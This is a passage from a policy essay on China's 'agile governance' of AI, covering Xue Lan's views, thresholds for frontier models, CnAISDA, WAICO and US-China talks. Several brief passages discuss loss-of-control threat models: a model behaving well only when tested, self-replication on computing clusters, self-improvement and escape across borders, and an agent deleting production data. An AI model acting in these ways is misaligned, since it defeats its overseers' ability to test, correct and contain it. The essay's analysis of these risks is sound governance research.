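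They are probably right that officials had reasons and plans, but an internal government plan does not help a firm that cannot see it. The correction was not quick, either. Alibaba's exclusive dealing had gone on for more than five years, and the regulator had said publicly in November 2019 that it would investigate such cases when the time was right. The regulator opened the case in December 2020 and imposed the fine less than four months later.

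Kuo raises the possibility that the campaign was "agility of a different kind". Officials did act fast in the end, but the campaign does badly by Xue's own criteria because they let the problem grow, then used very heavy tools, and treated the companies as opponents. Xue's complaint in 2024 that unstable policy makes Chinese investors short-sighted is also hard to square with defending the campaign. It better illustrates what agile governance was supposed to replace. The campaign may also help explain why AI firms take mild guidance seriously, since they have seen what can follow.

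### The push for a comprehensive AI law

China still has no national law devoted to AI, and the government has changed its mind about how urgently it needs one. In 2023 the State Council announced that it would work towards an AI law, and scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences quickly published their own draft. The editors' introduction to *人工智能法* (2024), a set of essays by legal scholars, describes faster legislation as the mainstream academic view by 2024, although the scholars still disagreed about the law's aims and structure.

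Zhou Guangquan, a senior member of the legislature's constitution and law committee, told a forum in 2025 that he saw no immediate urgency to legislate on AI, and he was reluctant to copy the EU's risk-based approach, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). Zhou is also dean of Tsinghua's law school, so support for a gradual approach at the university extends beyond Xue's institutes.

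The government sped up again in 2026, when the State Council's agenda included faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*. After a state planning commission press conference in November, the business outlet Caixin reported that China would accelerate a "basic" and comprehensive law.

Xue's doubts about comprehensive rules suggest that he would be wary of a statute that tries to settle everything, but they do not rule out a law. A short statute could name the responsible agency, set out people's rights and fix how often regulators must review their rules, while leaving the technical duties to documents that are easier to change. This would also provide the predictability he has asked for. A long code with fixed duties for named kinds of system would be much harder to reconcile with his argument.

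The current debate leaves both options open. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in a Hong Kong journal, warns against building the law around a list of risks, because AI systems differ so much in ability and setting. Yao Xu of Fudan University in Shanghai argues for legislation by "moving fast in small steps" in Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026). If the legislature passes a detailed code anyway, that will be good evidence that agile governance has influenced China's policy vocabulary more than its lawmaking.

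### Xue's part

Xue deserves some credit for the phrase "agile governance" because he chaired the committee that put it into the 2019 principles. Later drafters may have taken it from those principles, though the World Economic Forum had used it a year earlier.

Xue's advice could plausibly have influenced the 2023 rules through the science ministry, which his committee advises. The internet regulator issued the strict draft alone, but the science ministry was one of the seven agencies that issued the softer final version. The industry ministry and the state planning commission were also among the seven, and both have their own reasons to protect a growing industry. Xue is known to have had access to officials, but no known record connects him to any particular amendment.

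Other explanations need no adviser at all:

- **The economy was weak.** Official youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. On 12 July Premier Li Qiang met the big platform companies to offer them support, and the final rules came out the next day.
- **China was behind the United States.** Washington had restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, and no Chinese company yet had a model as good as OpenAI's.
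- **Companies had much to lose.** A duty to guarantee true output would have hit every developer, and all of them could comment on the draft.
- **Chinese officials often let a new industry grow before they regulate it.** In China Focus' *Click Click Boom w/ Lizhi Liu*, this is how Liu accounts for the rise of e-commerce, which the state tolerated for years before it imposed harsh rules.

The slowdown best explains why the softer version came when it did. The habit of waiting explains tolerance in general, but not why the regulator published a draft within five months of ChatGPT's release. Concern about political content explains the early draft, because a chatbot produces text for millions of people and the Chinese state has long been quick to regulate mass media.

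Quick, narrow rulemaking is also common in China well outside AI. In 2026, a vice-minister of justice said the government was actively using a "small, quick, flexible" model of legislation, according to the state-run news site Huanqiu. The measures he listed included an amendment to the food safety law and rules on resupplying cruise ships, where it is hard to see Xue's influence.

Most likely, officials already wanted to relax the draft for economic reasons and could draw on a respectable theory that described relaxation as good governance. Xue had done more than most people to make that theory available. His work may have made the change easier, but it would probably have happened without him.

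### Whether other countries could use it

Kuo asks whether other countries can adopt agile governance or whether it is too closely tied to China's system. The answer depends largely on how freely a regulator can change its approach. In China, a ministry can write binding rules in a few months, and courts have no power to strike them down. Firms seldom fight a regulator openly, so an informal request may be enough to make them comply.

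An American agency usually has to publish a proposal, collect comments, answer the important ones and defend the result in court. Since 2024, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. An agency that rewrote its AI rules every six months would spend much of its time on litigation, and companies might wait for the outcome.

Legislatures can avoid part of this problem by fixing a duty in law and leaving its content open to revision. California did this with Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026. Zhang and colleagues explain that the law requires large developers of frontier AI to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer can update its framework as its models change, without a new vote, and the state can hold the company to what it has published. Sandboxes work under independent courts too, and Britain's financial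 regulator opened an influential one in 2016.

The individual tools therefore work fairly well in other countries, provided that a legislature authorises them in advance. The wide discretion of a Chinese ministry does not transfer well, and countries with strong courts have good reasons not to want it. Judges who require a regulator to explain its decisions will delay some useful corrections, but they also make it harder for officials to ignore a practice for five years and then punish it in four months, and they give some protection against a regulator that has grown too close to the firms it consults.

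## Whether agile governance can handle catastrophic and cross-border risks

Agile governance relies on regulators learning from mistakes, so it needs mistakes that people can survive and mostly undo. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026, posed risks of this kind. As Zhang and colleagues describe, the national computer emergency centre warned that the agent might misunderstand a user and delete emails or core production data, and regulators quickly restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned firms. The restrictions came after the agent had spread, but a country can recover from losing some emails while its regulators learn.

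Under agile governance, regulators revise rules as they learn from problems, but they cannot safely learn about engineered pathogens this way. An attack planned with an AI system's help could kill millions of people before anyone revised a rule. If people lost control of an AI system, they might never get to revise the rules, because they could no longer correct the system.

Suppose, for illustration, that each new frontier model has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. After 50 models, released monthly over about four years, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Good revisions to the rules would lower the risk from later models, but regulators would have to base them on something other than the disaster itself.

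Defenders of agile governance can reply that regulators also learn from near misses, as they do in aviation. This works if small failures come before large ones and resemble them. Clumsy attempts at misuse will probably come before catastrophic ones. It is less clear that loss of control would be preceded by such warnings, since a system capable of escaping its developers' control might also behave well whenever they test it.

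### What Xue has said about extreme risks

Xue has publicly acknowledged these dangers since at least May 2024, when he co-signed *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* in the journal Science. The lead authors were Andrew Yao and two other Turing Award winners, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The full text, with a Chinese translation, is in Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024). The co-signers warned that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and made several demands:

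- Large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.
- Strict requirements should take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, and relax if progress slows.
- Developers should have to prove that their plans keep risk acceptable, using a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence that others can check.
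- Outside auditors should have deep access to frontier models from the start of development.
- Regulators should protect whistleblowers, require reports of incidents and monitor the use of supercomputers.

The Chinese translation omits the words about whistleblowers and incident reports. It is loose in other places too, so this may be carelessness.

The article partly fits agile governance, since Xue and his co-signers wanted expert agencies with the power to act swiftly and worried about inflexible laws that soon go out of date. But it would also require developers to prove safety in advance, which is much stricter than the light, non-punitive tools Xue usually recommends. Its passage on mitigation goes further and says governments must be prepared to halt the development of exceptionally capable systems if worrying capabilities appear.

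By mid-2025 he had also signed two of the three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Carnegie Endowment). One, from September 2024, called on governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". He was also the lead drafter of a paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good.

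His public list of risks has varied. At a forum in Shenzhen in January 2026, he named malicious misuse, technical flaws such as hallucination, and systemic effects on jobs and incomes (Zhou, 2026, *Experts call for better governance to deal with AI risks*). In his July interview with People's Daily, he replaced technical flaws with loss of control, which he called the most concerning of the three. Given what he had signed in 2024, this probably reflected a change in emphasis more than a change in his views.

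In the same interview, translated by Pekingnology, he said that "advance preparation is essential" and that past experience is no guide to new problems. This is a large concession, because his theory is about revising rules in light of experience. It suggests he does not expect revision alone to deal with the worst risks.

He has been less clear about a pause in AI development. He told the interviewer that more and more people in the industry were asking whether to "hit the pause button". When she asked whether a pause could work, he described the danger that AI might keep improving itself without human engineers until nobody could know how capable it would become. He agreed that this stage "must be avoided", but didn't say whether a pause could work. In October he reported that the head of Anthropic had called on frontier companies to pause, and again gave no opinion.

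Xue is therefore committed to ultimate human control and opposed to AI improving itself without human involvement. He has co-signed a text calling for governments to be able to stop AI development. He has not said that they should stop it now, what finding would justify stopping, or how one country could check that another had stopped. The lack of a criterion for stopping matters most for his theory, because a regulator who must prevent AI from reaching a certain stage has to be able to tell when it is close.

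### Thresholds fixed in advance

One way to repair agile governance is to leave most rules easy to revise but fix a few thresholds before any model reaches them. The American analyst Holden Karnofsky calls these "if-then commitments": if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must already be in place. People who disagree about how soon X will arrive can still agree on the rule. It also imposes a fairly small burden if X never arrives, which should appeal to a government worried about holding back development.

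Zhang and colleagues propose that AI developers in China adopt frontier safety policies, documents in which a company names dangerous capabilities, says how it will test for them, and commits to specific safeguards at each capability threshold. Two of them work at Tsinghua, and they cite Xue's writing on emergency management, but the proposal is not Xue's.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a voluntary framework of this type in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. For example, a developer might test whether its model makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain. If the model approached the yellow line, the developer would add protections and oversight before continuing. Crossing the red line could lead to limits on release or further development.

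China's existing emergency system could accommodate such policies. The Emergency Response Law divides emergency work into four phases, and official guidelines from September 2025 apply these phases to generative AI. The national emergency plan also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

| Phase | What the 2025 guidelines ask of providers | What Zhang and colleagues would add |
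|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Prepare before an emergency | Capability thresholds with safeguards attached, and direct channels to the authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Monitor continuously | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities, and checks on computing clusters for AI copying itself |
| Response and rescue | Act swiftly | Suspending public and internal access to a critically dangerous model |
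| Recovery and reconstruction | Assess their own response | Investigations without blame, revised policies and regular exercises |

Frontier safety policies mainly serve the first two phases. If a threshold has triggered the right safeguards, the third may never be necessary.

Chinese rules still lack thresholds for catastrophic risk. The 2025 standard used for the pre-release assessment deals mostly with content, discrimination, commercial fairness and individual rights. Under a February 2024 draft, providers were to pay attention to AI that could replicate itself, write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it is not binding. Zhang and colleagues suggest that regulators should register a model only if its developer has a frontier safety policy and the model passes tests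 for catastrophic risk.

Registration may come too late, though. China's generative AI rules exempt models that the public cannot use, and the self-improvement that worries Xue would probably begin inside a laboratory. A rule against it would have to cover internal models, as the Science article's proposal does by giving auditors access from the start of development.

Open models raise a different problem. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can keep a copy, so suspending access, the main tool in the third phase, achieves little. In his October essay, Xue recommends that China share more high-quality base models with other countries as open source, but he does not give a capability level at which China should stop. A threshold that applies before weights are released is perhaps the most useful one China could adopt, because a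 release cannot be undone.

Xue and his co-signers pointed out in 2024 that tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. With slightly different instructions or further training, a model may do better than it did in the test, so regulators would have to set thresholds well below the level they fear. Zhang and colleagues add that tests may miss threats nobody has foreseen.

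Even a well-chosen threshold may not last. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first frontier safety policy, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, saying that one company could not solve the problem alone. Eight of the twenty signatories to the international safety commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit, including all three Chinese companies that signed, have not published the frameworks they promised.

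A state could enforce thresholds better than companies enforce their own promises, but under agile governance a ministry that can tighten a limit in a month can loosen it just as fast. It is most likely to do so when a domestic company is about to cross the limit. The thresholds would need to be easy to tighten and hard to loosen. Loosening one could, for instance, require a public review by a body with no responsibility for promoting the industry. Xue has not proposed such a safeguard. Without one, the thresholds would depend on officials refusing to loosen them when the pressure to do so is greatest.

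### CnAISDA and who does the testing

Thresholds need a competent body to test models against them. Britain and the United States set up government institutes that test frontier models, and China's declared counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It launched in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris, at an event co-hosted by I-AIIG.

CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations. Its founders are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two research bodies linked to the industry ministry. Tsinghua is at the centre of the network, since CnAISDA's address and telephone number are there and its leading figures include Xue and Yao. The former diplomat Fu Ying, also at Tsinghua, has been its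 main public advocate.

Singer and colleagues found that its chief function was to represent China abroad. It did not appear to be set up to test models itself, although several of its members tested them. The researchers think its leading experts are sincerely worried about catastrophic risk, but that the government probably supports it mostly to take part in international discussions. Its name also suggests two audiences, since "safety" comes first in English and "development" in Chinese.

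Its activities have mostly stayed the same since then. In July 2025 Chinese companies signed a slightly expanded set of voluntary safety commitments under its name, though DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, did not sign this one. That October the same three researchers wrote in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget and had taken little substantive action on global-scale risks.

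In July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door session in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including foreign officials. According to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), Yao described his Tsinghua team's work on automated safety tests, and Xue spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities. CnAISDA promised further research on evaluation and standards. The discussion had become more technical, but CnAISDA's members still did the testing described there. A regulator seeking an official verdict on whether a model had crossed a red line would still have to choose among those members.

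### Xue's plan for international institutions

National thresholds cannot contain a pathogen or an escaped model that crosses borders. In his October essay on what governments should do together, Xue argues that the UN has legitimacy but lacks the resources to carry out decisions, that the AI summits remain forums for discussion, and that industry self-regulation lacks public accountability. Safety institutes have also divided into blocs with incompatible tests, so nobody can check one country's test results for a model against another's. He cites Anthropic's Mythos, which can find software vulnerabilities on a large scale by itself, and calls the shortage of shared tests a matter of survival.

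He proposes giving each layer a different job. The UN would concentrate on helping countries build their capacity. Standards bodies and research institutes would handle technical matters such as testing. The great powers would settle the most sensitive issues between themselves or in small groups. "Interface rules" would connect the layers, for example by setting how the UN recognises a technical standard or how a bargain between two powers becomes a multilateral rule.

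Xue also gives a large role to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body initiated by China and established in Shanghai in July 2026. It had 29 founding members, and eight more countries had joined by October. He wants it to begin with mutual recognition of safety tests and large-scale training in using open-source models. Its first working groups would deal with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, and loss of control.

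Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's test results without repeating the work. Both countries would need to use similar tasks, put similar effort into drawing out a model's abilities, and agree on a pass mark. This is feasible in principle, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already used the British institute's testing software. It is harder for the most dangerous capabilities, because a good biological weapons test contains knowledge that governments want to keep secret. American policymakers also worry that technical cooperation will help China improve dual-use systems, and the US government has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of CnAISDA's founders, on a trade blacklist.

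Most of WAICO's founders are from the Global South, and Xue says that perhaps only China and the United States can build the largest models. Mutual recognition among the members would help many countries decide which products to buy, but it would do much less about catastrophic risk unless American developers took part.

The plan is also hard to reconcile with Xue's complaint about fragmentation. He faults the existing network of safety institutes for excluding countries, and India for starting another network, but presents China's new organisation, WAICO, as a step towards solving the problem. He warns that layers without interface rules will make fragmentation worse, and raises the questions those rules would have to settle, but doesn't answer them. WAICO currently adds another institution, though it could still reduce fragmentation if its tests were open to non-members and followed standards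 written elsewhere.

His endorsement of official policy is another reason for caution. He praises Xi Jinping's programme and says that China is filling a vacuum in safety governance, but does not mention that China's own rules lack tests for catastrophic risk. He observes that most economies retreat from regulation when it threatens their competitiveness, citing the EU, but does not consider whether China would do the same. WAICO is plainly a state priority. In October Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang invited the business leaders on a Tsinghua advisory board chaired by Tim Cook to support it, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). The essay is partly a case for Chinese leadership, though that does not make shared tests a bad idea.

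### The US-China talks

Xue expected the first priority in US-China talks to be a system for notifying each other of frontier-model risks, because such a system is technical and could build basic trust. He was roughly right, though the idea was already public. Before the two presidents met in September 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security.

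Xi and Trump agreed in May to hold government talks on AI. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first round in September, as part of trade negotiations in New York, the Chinese commerce ministry said. Later that month the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The official texts in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the American one calls AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Contacts have also taken place outside the executive branch, including a discussion Senator Bernie Sanders convened in 2026.

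On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next round, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, to include sharing good practice in testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, the day before the summit, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

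Existing rules on incident reporting offer some models. California requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Rival governments would need that last provision even more than companies do, since each may fear that the other will use a warning against it.

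The agreed channel is also narrower than what Xue proposed, because it covers only incidents and he wants the two countries to exchange information about risks. If a model escaped, a warning could help the other country protect its networks. It would be far more useful to warn the other country when a model in training is close to being able to escape, because there would still be time to prevent it. But that would also reveal to a competitor how far ahead the laboratory is.
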